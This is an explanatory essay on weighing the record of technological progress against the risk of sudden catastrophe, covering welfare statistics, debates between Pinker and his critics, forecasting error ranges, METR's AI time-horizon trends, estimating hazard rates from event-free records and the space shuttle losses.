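# Weighing a record of technological progress against the risk of sudden disaster

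## The argument from past progress and what it leaves open

The argument from past progress is that a new technology will probably turn out well because earlier technologies did and most measures of human welfare have been improving for a long time. People apply it mainly to transformative technologies, which could change economic and social life about as much as industrialisation did, and at present mostly to artificial intelligence. Their opponents fear an unprecedented disaster, in the extreme case an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. The two sides often agree about the history but disagree about how much anyone can infer from it about an event that has not happened yet.

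Several commentaries cite past progress as a reason for optimism about AI. Rikki Schlott's *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* (2026) was published in November by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. The rest of its title claims that history "reminds us that tech makes lives better, not worse". An opinion column in The Washington Times (2026) accepts that AI may widen gaps in wealth and opportunity, but argues that progress has always come with such gaps. Dossier's newsletter piece *The AI Moral Panic Will Pass, Just Like All The Other Ones* reviews nine scares, including Socrates' concerns about writing, the "bicycle face" of the 1890s and fears about the internet, and argues that there is little reason to think AI will be the exception.

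Short pieces like these skip steps. In the form that is hardest to knock down, the argument goes roughly like this:

- Over the past two centuries most measures of human welfare have improved a great deal.
- Luck does not explain it. People gained knowledge, built technologies and institutions on it, and repaired much of the damage these did along the way.
- People are still doing all of that.
- The new technology resembles the earlier ones in the respects that mattered.
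- So it will probably turn out well too.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about causes. Without it, the argument is only trend extrapolation (forecasting a quantity by continuing its past path), and nobody should bet much on a trend merely because it has been rising. The claim of resemblance is the one people most often leave unstated. CSTA's *Technology has Vastly Improved our World* (2019), an essay on a site of the Computer Science Teachers Association, states it outright, calling AI "simply the current technology". The economist Robin Hanson has his own version, which depends heavily on the choice of comparison cases.

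### The welfare figures

Child mortality is probably the clearest case. The share of children who die before their fifth birthday has fallen by about 60% worldwide since 1990, according to UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026). UN IGME's *Levels and trends in child mortality* (2026), from the United Nations group that produces the estimates, credits decades of investment in immunization, newborn care, nutrition and basic health services. WHO's *Child mortality (under 5 years)* also lists wider access to immunization first among the causes. So the optimist can point to what caused the decline as well as to the decline itself.

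The share of the world's people living in extreme poverty, on less than $3.00 a day after adjusting for local prices, fell from about 60% in 1950 to 10% in 2025, according to the World Bank's *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long time horizon*. The population more than tripled over that period, yet the number of people in extreme poverty fell from around 1.5 billion to a little over 800 million; the World Bank (2026) counted 824 million in 2024. Worldwide life expectancy rose from 31 years to 72, according to figures CSTA takes from Hans Rosling's *Factfulness* (2018). From 1970 to 2015, the undernourished share of humanity fell from 28% to 11%.

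These changes are enormous, and no serious critic of the optimist denies them. But progress has been less steady than the usual account suggests. According to UNICEF, under-five mortality fell by 3.9% a year between 2000 and 2015 but has fallen by only 1.5% a year since. At the current rate it would take about 46 years to halve, compared with about 18 at the earlier rate. Poverty reduction has stalled over the last decade. Much of the earlier fall happened in India and in China, where the number of extremely poor people went from a billion in 1990 to almost none by 2015. The World Bank describes progress outside those two countries as "much more modest". If current trends continue, it expects extreme poverty to be higher in 2050 than it is now.

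Averages also hide how the poorest people fare. Global consumption has risen 70% since 1990 while the extreme poor have seen little improvement, according to the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*. This is partly because anyone who rises above $3.00 a day is no longer counted in the group. The claim about progress over two centuries still stands, but the claim that the causes of that progress are still as strong as before looks weaker in 2026 than it did in 2015.

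### Pinker on existential threats

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the book-length case in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), which goes chapter by chapter through measures like these, including life, health, wealth, peace and safety. He expects sceptics to bring up nuclear war or a runaway machine, and he answers them in a chapter on existential threats, which he also adapted as a newspaper essay. He concedes early on that no one can promise a cataclysm will never happen, and argues instead about how people should think about one.

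Pinker's main reply is that people solve problems. Predictions of mass starvation failed because agronomy improved and families got smaller. Predictions of resource exhaustion failed because scarcity raised prices, which made people conserve and look for substitutes. He also argues that technology has made this a uniquely safe era for the species. Our ancestors could do nothing about an asteroid, whereas it is now feasible to spot one early and nudge it off course. He calls climate change and nuclear war real and nowhere near solved, but points to an 85% fall in the size of nuclear arsenals and a 44% fall in carbon dioxide per dollar of GDP. However, total emissions can rise while emissions per dollar fall, and the size of an arsenal doesn't measure the chance of war. In the book, Pinker describes a "conditionally optimistic" view in which problems don't solve themselves, but people can solve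 them if they keep doing what has worked so far.

Warnings can also do harm, and Pinker has real cases of this. On his account, fear of a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and fear of an Iraqi bomb served to justify the invasion of 2003. Predictions of doom may also make people fatalistic. In a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, most of the respondents who thought their way of life would probably end within a century agreed that people should therefore concentrate on looking after themselves and those they love, though such a survey cannot show whether the gloom came before the selfishness. The false alarm over the missile gap was so bad because it made a nuclear catastrophe more likely, which makes it an awkward example for a general case against alarm. It is a good reason to be careful about which dangers one announces,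 but it will persuade only people who already take at least one danger of that size seriously.

In *Our Final Hour* (2003), the astronomer Martin Rees described about a dozen ways humanity could wreck itself, and other writers can always add more. Rees and Pinker made a bet about a biological one. Pinker objects that people treat a scenario as probable when they can picture it, so the more disasters they can picture, the higher they estimate the total risk. Since attention and money are finite, each exotic scenario takes some away from climate change and nuclear war.

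This seems largely right as psychology. But Pinker describes the exotic dangers as having "minuscule or unknown probabilities", and a minuscule probability is very different from an unknown one. He also argues that when an expert gives a rare event in a complex system a probability of 0.01 or 0.0001, the number essentially reflects the expert's own confidence, because nobody can replay history thousands of times and count. If so, nobody can justifiably call the probability minuscule either.

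Pinker groups the fear of AI takeover with the fear of the Y2K bug, which was expected to make computers fail when their two-digit dates rolled over to 2000. The world spent about a hundred billion dollars on reprogramming, and he notes that many countries and small businesses that had done nothing had no trouble. He argues that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate, and that although evolution combined the two in humans, a designed system need not. He also argues that engineers clever enough to build an all-powerful machine would not be so foolish as to put it in charge of everything without testing it. In a letter that the blog Why Evolution Is True published in 2019, he added that most AI researchers at the time dismissed the threat. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now*, answers the point about foolish engineers by noting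 that people did build nuclear weapons, and for reasons that seemed morally impeccable to them.

### What a record of averages cannot measure

Aaronson is a useful critic because he agrees with Pinker's facts and with his reading of them, and does not even think AI is the most pressing danger. He objects to Pinker's optimism. He imagines a book published in 1923 about how much better life had become for Europe's Jews since their emancipation. Its author would admit that some freak event could undo it all, but would then point out how much would have to go wrong at once: antisemites would have to control nearly the whole continent, be bent on murder and competent at it, and their victims would have to be unable to get out. The sober forecast in 1923 was more improvement with a few setbacks. The Holocaust is an example of *discontinuous harm*, damage that arrives suddenly and on a scale that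 could not be predicted from the preceding trend.

One can object that Aaronson picked his year knowing what came next. The dull forecast has often been right, so his example proves that such a break can happen but not how often. That is fair, but it helps the optimist less than it might seem, because the welfare figures don't show the frequency either. A line drawn from a life expectancy of 31 years to one of 72 doesn't show the Holocaust, since an average over billions of people can keep rising through a horror of that size. The only event that would have to show up is one large enough to end the series, and it cannot be in the data yet.

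A forecaster therefore also needs the *hazard rate*, which is the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Aaronson's example is a 0.5% chance of nuclear war each year, which accumulates to about 39% over a century.

A long record without disaster may lower an estimate of the risk only slightly. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the yearly chance of nuclear war is 0.5% or 0.05%. The 50% they give each rate is their *prior*, the probability a person gives a claim before taking a piece of evidence into account. The *posterior* is the probability afterwards. Seventy-five years without a nuclear war would happen about 69% of the time at the higher rate and 96% of the time at the lower one, so this record lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 42%. Child mortality could have fallen just as fast at either rate, as long as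 no war came.

Priors often come from a *base rate*, which is how often an outcome has occurred among comparable past cases. Pinker notes that a typical mammal species lasts around a million years, which implies very roughly a one-in-a-million chance of extinction per year. The past cases a forecaster chooses as comparable are the *reference class*, and the estimate can change greatly with that choice. Pinker also remarks that most of the civilisations that ever existed are gone, and a forecaster who treats the modern world as one more civilisation will arrive at a far higher figure than one who uses mammal species. Dossier's nine scares are also a reference class, but an odd one for estimating the risk of extinction, because the fears on the list were about memory, morals, posture and privacy, not human extinction.

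A *fat-tailed distribution*, which matters particularly for wars and epidemics, is one in which a few extreme cases make up much of the total, so averages of past data mislead. Someone who had used the average of Europe's war deaths from 1816 to 1913 to predict the next thirty years would have been badly wrong. Pinker recognises this problem and argues that the few points far out in the tail scatter too much for anyone to fit a reliable curve. He concludes that the mathematics is of little help and that all we know is that "very bad things can happen". That seems reasonable, but it doesn't support a low estimate of the risk.

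### Three separate questions

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating three questions: whether the average outcome will improve, how likely a disaster is, and what anyone should do about it. Answering one doesn't necessarily answer the others. Suppose a technology had a 95% chance of doubling everyone's income and a 5% chance of ending civilisation. The average outcome would be a large gain, and someone who predicted that all would be well would probably be right, but few people would board an aeroplane that had a 5% chance of crashing.

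The welfare figures and the recent slowdown are evidence about the average. If extreme poverty does rise by 2050, that will be bad news about the trend but hardly any evidence about a sudden cataclysm. The Y2K episode and the lifespan of mammals bear on how likely a disaster is. The missile gap and the survey on fatalism bear on what to do, and in particular on what to say in public, because a warning can be both demoralising and true. Aaronson makes this point about conditional optimism, which he grants is useful, but he is troubled by "the gap between the usefulness of a view and its probable truth". Pinker urges people to prioritise threats but offers no rule for how probable a threat must be to deserve the world's attention. People who fear disaster also confuse these questions, usually by going straight from "this could kill everyone" to "so we must stop it" without asking how likely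 it is or what would be lost by stopping it.

This suggests an order of work for a forecaster or policymaker. The first step is to project the average record forward, with a realistic error range. The second is to estimate separately the chance of a catastrophe that has not happened. That involves asking whether a quiet stretch is a lasting improvement or a lucky run (researchers still dispute this for war deaths since 1945), which past cases the new technology resembles, and how earlier warnings about technology turned out. The third is to check for the belief that one's own time is exceptional, and to ask how likely it was in advance that the present century would be the decisive one. The last is to consult other people's forecasts, including those of people who disagree with each other, before basing a decision on the resulting probability.

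## Projecting the record forward with an error range

The best guide to how far off an extrapolated trend is likely to be in twenty years is how similar extrapolations did in the past. Technology costs are useful for checking this because people have recorded them for many technologies over decades. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, gathered cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to milk and polystyrene, and tested a simple forecasting rule on the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen.

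Costs have changed very differently across technologies. The price of a watt of solar capacity fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. Coal costs about the same as it did in 1890, adjusted for inflation, and nuclear electricity became two or three times as expensive. A general law that technology gets cheaper would not have predicted all three, so the rule takes each technology's rate from its own record.

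### The model

Farmer and Lafond work with the logarithm of cost, because a steady percentage fall is a straight line in logarithms. Each year's log cost equals last year's, plus a constant drift, plus a random shock:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the log cost, μ is the drift (negative when costs are falling) and n is the shock. The standard deviation of the shocks, K, measures how noisy the technology's record is. Statisticians call this model a random walk with drift. Each year starts from where the last one ended, so the effects of shocks last and accumulate. The more familiar method fits a straight line through all the points and treats each year's deviation as temporary, so a bad year has no effect on the next one.

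To forecast τ years ahead, the rule takes today's log cost and adds τ times the average yearly change over the past m years. One source of error is future shocks, whose variance adds up to τK² after τ years. The other is the slope. Nobody knows the true drift, only an average of m noisy changes, and that average has a variance of K²/m. A mistake in the slope repeats every year, so after τ years it contributes τ²K²/m. Adding the two gives

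variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The contribution from future shocks grows in proportion to the horizon, while the contribution from the slope grows with its square. They are equal when τ = m. So anyone who forecasts further ahead than their records go back should worry more about the slope than about future surprises. (K is also only an estimate, which widens the range a little more when m is small.)

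Suppose a cost has been falling by 10% a year with yearly noise of 15%, roughly the record of solar modules. A forecaster has data on 20 yearly changes and wants to look 20 years ahead. The central forecast is e^(−0.10 × 20), or about 14% of today's cost. The formula gives a standard deviation of 0.15 × √(20 + 400/20), or about 0.95, in the logarithm of cost. One standard deviation therefore multiplies or divides the forecast by e^0.95, or about 2.6, which gives a range from 5% to 35% of today's cost. With only five past changes the factor would be 4.5, and even with an endless record it would still be about 2.

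### How the rule did

Farmer and Lafond tested the rule by hindcasting, which means forecasting from only the data available in some past year and comparing the forecast with what happened. They made 6,391 forecasts, each based on only the five most recent yearly changes and extending up to 20 years ahead. Many of these overlap, so they amount to far fewer independent tests, and the statistical checks allow for that.

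The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it implied. This was because the formula treats shocks as independent from year to year, while in the data a year of unusually fast progress tended to be followed by another. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each shock carry over into the next year. They chose the amount of carry-over (0.63) that best matched the errors they had already seen, and with that one adjustment the formula fitted well at nearly every horizon.

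In the worked example, the fuller formula raises the factor from 2.6 to about 3.6 and widens the range to between 4% and 49% of today's cost. The chance that the technology will cost more in twenty years than it does now rises from about 2% to about 6%. The simpler formula gives the same central estimate, but a forecaster who uses it will be badly overconfident.

Still, this is a good result for extrapolation. Some technologies broke from their trends, but not often or sharply enough to make forecasting useless. Longer windows gave smaller errors, at least up to 16 years, the longest that could be tested properly with the data. Expert opinion doesn't have an obviously better record. Forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades, and simple extrapolation has beaten individual forecasters in other fields too. Beyond about 11 years, the rule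 slightly overestimated progress, though few of the records are long enough to test this well.

My main reservation would be an odd one to put to engineers, but it matters for anyone arguing from past progress.

The test left out 13 technologies with no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, crude oil, petrol, maize and cane sugar. Farmer and Lafond identified these from the full record, which a forecaster in the past would not have had. So the test shows how well one can forecast a technology that kept improving, but it is much weaker evidence of whether a given technology will keep improving. A list of welfare measures chosen because they have all improved has the same flaw.

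The technologies that improved fastest were also the noisiest, which is a reason to give their forecasts a wider error range. Milk production improved by about 2% a year, with noise of about 2%. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by 57% a year, or 0.84 in logarithms, with noise of 0.83 on the same logarithmic scale.

### Whether knowing the cause helps

The argument from past progress depends on a claim about causes, so extrapolating a cause, usually production experience, might give better forecasts. On an experience curve, cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total quantity ever produced doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) applies the same kind of hindcast to 51 of the technologies, and gives the experience curve an advantage by supplying it with the true future production figures.

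Forecasting cost from total production did only slightly better than the plain time trend. Production usually grows exponentially, and the running total grows even more smoothly, so it rises by nearly the same percentage each year. If total production grows by 30% a year and cost falls by 10%, a forecaster can attribute the fall to production or to the passing of time and get nearly the same answer.

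Forecasts based on production and forecasts based on time would diverge if production suddenly stopped or sped up. A government deciding whether to subsidise solar panels needs to know whether production drives the cost down, and Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established this. They also warn that their records came from published examples of experience curves, which probably makes the sample biased. The same caution applies to optimism about technology in general, because a good fit to the past is weak evidence for any particular explanation of why things improved, and forecasts depend on that explanation once conditions change.

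### The choice of window

The forecast for child mortality depends heavily on whether one projects the pace before 2015 or the pace since. The choice of period matters even more when growth is fast and the record is short, as with AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and compares their results with the time skilled people need for the same tasks. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the model is predicted to succeed about half the time.

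METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a different doubling time for each starting year. The last column below extends each trend for two years from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which had a measured horizon of 320 minutes.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 70 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 250 hours |
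| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 1,570 hours |

At 40 hours a week, the forecasts range from under two weeks of work to about nine months. They depend on the tasks and testing software as well as the starting year. Before METR revised its tasks and software, its doubling time for the period since 2024 was 109 days, or about tenfold growth a year.

Longer windows of past data worked better for forecasting technology costs, but a long window helps only if the underlying process has stayed the same. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the first hint of a faster trend rested on only six data points, but that the January update supported it. The post still predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of computing spending.

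So far, the steeper projections have been more accurate. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee writes that the 2019–2025 trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Only a month after making forecasts for the year, the employee thought the ones about software were much too conservative. According to the update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR had added a warning by May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

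The measurements have their own error, which a doubling time does not show. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which the reanalysis could not test.

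However, equal proportional increases in human task time may not be equally difficult for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. METR's estimate for the 2024 model GPT-4o was about 5 minutes, so the steepest window in the table starts within this easier range, which may account for some of its rapid growth.

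METR published a longer set of tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of their report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), growth is still exponential on tasks that a computer can check, but models do worse on tasks that require judgement. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

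The critic Ramez Naam thinks the main problem is the gap between tests and real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he reports that the length of real research tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI, at an 80% success rate, grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. A few months at one company is a very short window by the standards of this section. But his complaint is fair, because an error range around a test score doesn't show how well the score reflects performance on real work.

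Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a separate METR study, which found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR cautions that this baseline period may have been unusually slow, which would make the later one look fast. The choice of models also matters. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump and otherwise no change of pace, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. Outsiders can't easily check, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

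The shape of the trend is also uncertain. METR fits an exponential because it has seen no sign of slowing, but it notes that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential too. Small differences in early data can put the estimated ceiling of such a curve almost anywhere. Farmer and Lafond's formula doesn't cover this uncertainty because it assumes constant drift. A forecaster can at least publish the forecasts from several windows of data and say which one they would bet on and why.

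### A bet on ten years of prices

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that the inflation-adjusted prices of five metals would fall over the next ten years. Ehrlich, who expected growing scarcity, chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten with his colleagues. All five prices fell, and in 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07. Optimists have cited the result ever since. But the economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski later applied the bet to other ten-year periods going back to 1900, and found that Ehrlich would have won more often than Simon.

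A decade of prices settles little because, in a random walk, drift grows in proportion to time and noise grows with its square root, so drift exceeds one standard deviation of noise only after about (K/μ)² years. That takes a little over two years for solar modules, but well over a decade for primary aluminium, which fell by about 2% a year with noise of 8%. Farmer and Lafond mention that they and colleagues examined more than a hundred minerals and found none whose price had changed by as much as a factor of ten over a century. With so little drift, a ten-year bet is close to a coin toss. The flat prices over a century fit Simon's broader view that scarcity would not send prices soaring rather well, but his winning the bet was poor evidence for it.

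### Outcomes and exposure

Even a perfect forecast of these series would leave out what nearly happened. *New Optimism Ignores Our Potential for Catastrophe*, a 2020 essay in Palladium, asks readers to imagine all the ways a period could have gone. However badly the seventeenth century had turned out, people with swords and muskets could not have ended the species, but by 1962 people had the means to do so. During the Cuban missile crisis, according to the essay, a Soviet submarine needed the consent of three officers to fire a nuclear weapon. Two were in favour, and the third, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. The typical outcome had improved since the seventeenth century, but the range of outcomes now had what the essay calls a "grim left tail" of possible catastrophes.

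The essay seems right that the welfare record can't show whether Arkhipov's refusal was close to inevitable or extraordinarily lucky. Its further claim, that the tail has grown thicker this century, is weaker because it rests on a list of dangers (climate change, engineered viruses, AI) and hand-drawn curves. Pinker's warning about judging risk by the number of disasters one can picture applies to this claim.

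In *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?*, the security writer Bruce Schneier accepts Pinker's figures on violence but points out that they describe the average person with average technology, while the danger comes from the most extreme person with the most extreme technology. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one person in a billion would use a weapon of mass destruction in a given year if they had one. If a thousand specialists can build one, the yearly chance that someone uses it is one in a million. If a hundred million people can, the chance is nearly 10%, even though the average person is just as peaceful.

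Schneier thinks that destructive power is growing exponentially while morality improves more or less in a straight line, and he describes Pinker's optimism as a bet that the two lines won't cross. He offers no data series for either line, though, and defences may improve along with weapons. He does supply a second thing to measure, *exposure*, which is how much people stand to lose if something goes wrong and how many ways it can go wrong. Forecasters can often project exposure with the same tools they use for welfare, using the number of warheads, the debts that banks carry or the cost of making a virus. Sometimes a single trend affects both welfare and exposure, since cheaper biology helps doctors and would also help a poisoner.

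Finance provides the best-known case of exposure growing while results stayed calm. From the mid-1980s the American economy became much steadier. In a 2004 speech, "The Great Moderation", Ben Bernanke, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, noted that the variability of output growth had halved and that of inflation had fallen by about two-thirds. He considered luck as an explanation but gave better monetary policy much of the credit. Over the same two decades, household debt rose from roughly two-thirds of disposable income to well over 100%, and banks came to rely heavily on short-term borrowing. The calm probably encouraged this, because lenders who have seen few defaults tend to lend more freely. In 2008 the financial system came close to collapse, and the worst recession since the 1930s followed.

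In 2004, putting the recent record into a formula like Farmer and Lafond's would have given a small K, and therefore a narrow range. The forecast would have looked most certain just as rising debt was making a large shock more damaging. A small K is reassuring only if exposure hasn't grown over the same period.

### What the range leaves out

This kind of projection is useful for quantities that change gradually and have a long record, preferably with similar series to test the method on. Examples are costs, child mortality and life expectancy. The range allows for some breaks in trend, because the hindcast errors include the breaks in the records of those 53 technologies. It does not allow for kinds of break that are absent from those records.

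Aaronson's illustrative 0.5% yearly chance of nuclear war comes to nearly 10% over twenty years, which is more than the 6% chance that the technology in the worked example will be more expensive then than it is today. This risk adds nothing to K, because the record contains no such war, and another decade of data without one would only narrow the range. The forecaster should therefore say that if no event occurs that is unlike any in the record, the cost in twenty years will probably be between 4% and 49% of today's. The probability of that condition has to be estimated separately, from different evidence.

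## Estimating the chance of a catastrophe that has not happened

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, a little over 80 years ago. Dividing the number of uses since then by the number of years gives a yearly hazard rate of zero, but hardly anyone believes the risk is zero. Statisticians have several standard methods for estimating a rate when no events have occurred. These methods give noticeably different answers, mostly because they start from different assumptions about the rate.

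### Three rules for a record with no events

The *rule of three* gives an upper bound on the yearly chance of an event that has not happened in n years. If that chance is p, the chance of n years in a row without the event is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 80 years the bound is 3.75% a year. At any higher rate, a quiet run this long would happen less than one time in twenty. The bound is the highest rate that fits the record reasonably well, though people sometimes quote it as an estimate of the risk.

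*Laplace's rule* gives 1/(n + 2) as the estimated annual chance of an event that has not happened in n years. For nuclear use, with n = 80, this is 1/82, or about 1.2% a year. The rule treats every rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely before seeing any data. This has the same effect as adding two imaginary years to the record, one with a nuclear attack and one without.

The statistician Harold Jeffreys wanted a starting point that gives the same answer whether the rate is written as a probability or, say, as odds. His *Jeffreys prior* adds half an imaginary attack and half an imaginary quiet year to the record. After n years without an attack, the estimate is 1/(2n + 2), or about 0.6% a year.

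Under Laplace's prior, the chance of m more quiet years after n of them is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). With n = 80, the chance of 50 more quiet years is 81/131, or 62%, which leaves about a 38% chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon in that time. Compounding a 1.2% annual chance over 50 years would give 46%, which is too high because it treats the rate as known, whereas each further quiet year would lower the estimate. The Jeffreys prior gives about a 22% chance of use over the same 50 years.

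The estimate also depends on the starting date. This record begins just after two nuclear attacks. If a forecaster counts 1945 as a year with an event, the record has one event in 81 years, and Laplace's rule gives 2/83, or 2.4% a year, twice the earlier figure. There are decent reasons to leave 1945 out, since only one country had the bomb and nobody could retaliate, but doing so is a choice that lowers the estimate.

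### Why the prior dominates

Because the record contains no events, these estimates rely on imaginary ones. Laplace's rule adds one event and the Jeffreys prior adds half of one, which is why the second estimate is about half the first. The 80 real years affect only the divisor. A forecaster who began with a tenth of an imaginary attack and one imaginary quiet year would get about 0.12% a year, and about 5% over the next 50 years. The same 80 years therefore give a 50-year estimate of 38% with Laplace's rule, 22% with the Jeffreys prior or 5% with this third starting assumption, and the record can do little to correct whichever assumption the forecaster chooses.

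Laplace's rule has a reputation for being neutral, but it also starts from assumptions that few people would accept if asked directly. Before any data, it implies a 50% chance of nuclear use in the first year and a 99% chance that the true rate is above 1% a year.

The record also does little to bring people with different priors together. The chance of 80 quiet years is 92% if the yearly hazard is 0.1% and 45% if it is 1%, so the record favours the lower rate by a factor of only about two. If these are the only two possibilities, someone who starts out 90% sure of the higher rate should still be about 81% sure of it after 80 quiet years, and someone who starts out giving it 10% should then give it about 5%. Both have updated correctly, but the gap between them has narrowed only from 80 percentage points to about 76. It would take around 330 quiet years to favour the lower rate by twenty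 to one.

The record is much better evidence against high rates than against low ones. If the chance of nuclear use had been 10% a year, the chance of 80 years without it would have been about 1 in 4,600, so anyone who expected frequent nuclear use was wrong, at least about the average rate.

All of this assumes that the rate stayed constant, but the number of nuclear powers rose from one to nine and the Cold War ended. It is hard to tell whether the absence of a catastrophe reflects a real change in the rate, and the same difficulty arises with the fat-tailed record of war deaths. A forecaster can get a better prior from comparable cases, from a view about how likely any given century was to be the decisive one, or from studying how the disaster would come about. The forecaster should publish the prior with the estimate, because readers who reject the prior have no reason to accept the estimate.

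### Twenty-four safe flights

The American space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew when Challenger broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman compared NASA's internal estimates of the risk in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report on the accident. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

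The 24 successful flights could hardly distinguish a risk of 1 in 100 per flight from a risk of 1 in 100,000. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is 79% at the higher risk and almost 100% at the lower. The rule of three would have given an upper bound of 12.5% per flight, Laplace's rule an estimate of 3.8%, and the Jeffreys prior 2%. The flights alone could not have justified an estimate anywhere near 1 in 100,000.

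A single failure was far more informative than the 24 successes before it. The failure was a thousand times as likely at the engineers' rate as at management's, whereas the run of successes was less than 1.3 times as likely at management's rate as at the engineers'. Someone who was 99% confident in management's figure and 1% confident in the engineers' before the first flight should have been about 89% confident in the engineers' figure after the accident.

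NASA lost two shuttles, Challenger and Columbia, in 135 flights before it retired the fleet in 2011, a rate of about 1 in 68. Columbia broke apart on re-entry in 2003. If the risk per flight was 1 in 100, as engineers estimated, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights was about 39%. At management's estimate of 1 in 100,000, it was about one in a million. NASA changed the shuttle after Challenger, so the flights are not repeated trials of one machine, but no plausible adjustment for that would make management's estimate credible.

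Engineers could estimate the shuttle's risk before a crash by using the record of earlier rockets. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets, and that great care might get the rate below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that comparing the shuttle with those rockets was unfair because the rockets carried no crew.

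Breaking a flight into its parts also provides more data. The shuttle's main engines had run for about 250,000 seconds, in tests and in flight, and had failed seriously perhaps 16 times. Thirteen of these failures came in the first half of that time, so the engines were clearly improving. Feynman still thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Since a mission used an engine for about 500 seconds, that came to a chance of 1 in 500 per engine per mission. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre estimated 1 in 300 for the engines, while their managers again claimed 1 in 100,000.

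### How near misses should count

The shuttle's record also contained warnings. On several flights before Challenger, hot gas had eroded the O-rings, the rubber seals that kept it from escaping through the joints of the solid-fuel boosters. On one flight the gas eroded a ring to a third of its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all. Likewise, a crack a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge shows that the design has failed, not that it has a safety factor of three, and nobody knows how far the next crack will go.

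An official who records a shuttle flight with an eroded O-ring simply as a success can discard strong evidence that the joint is flawed. Suppose, for illustration, that a sound joint shows erosion on 1 flight in 100 and never fails, while a flawed joint shows erosion on half its flights, and 1 in 20 of those erosions destroys the shuttle. A safe landing with an eroded ring is then about 48 times as likely with a flawed joint as with a sound one. If the official records only "landed safely", the same flight counts as very slight evidence that the joint is sound.

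A near miss doesn't always raise the estimated chance of disaster, because it is evidence about both how often danger arises and how often danger ends in disaster. If people already know how many hurricanes head for a city each decade, and are unsure only how many strike, a storm that turns away is mild evidence that strikes are rare. The eroded rings, by contrast, were alarming because nobody had expected any erosion.

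For nuclear war, it helps to estimate separately how often crises occur and how likely each is to end in nuclear use, then multiply the two. Two crises in 80 years, each with a 20% chance of ending in nuclear use, would amount to a risk of 0.5% a year, yet the world would have a 64% chance of getting through both without it. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) cites President Kennedy's own odds of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, "somewhere between one out of three and even". If he was right, that crisis alone, spread over 80 years, accounts for 0.4% to 0.6% a year, about as much as the whole Jeffreys estimate. But he may have been wrong. The number of crises is on record, while the chance that each would have ended in war is a judgement, though one that historians can at least debate with evidence.

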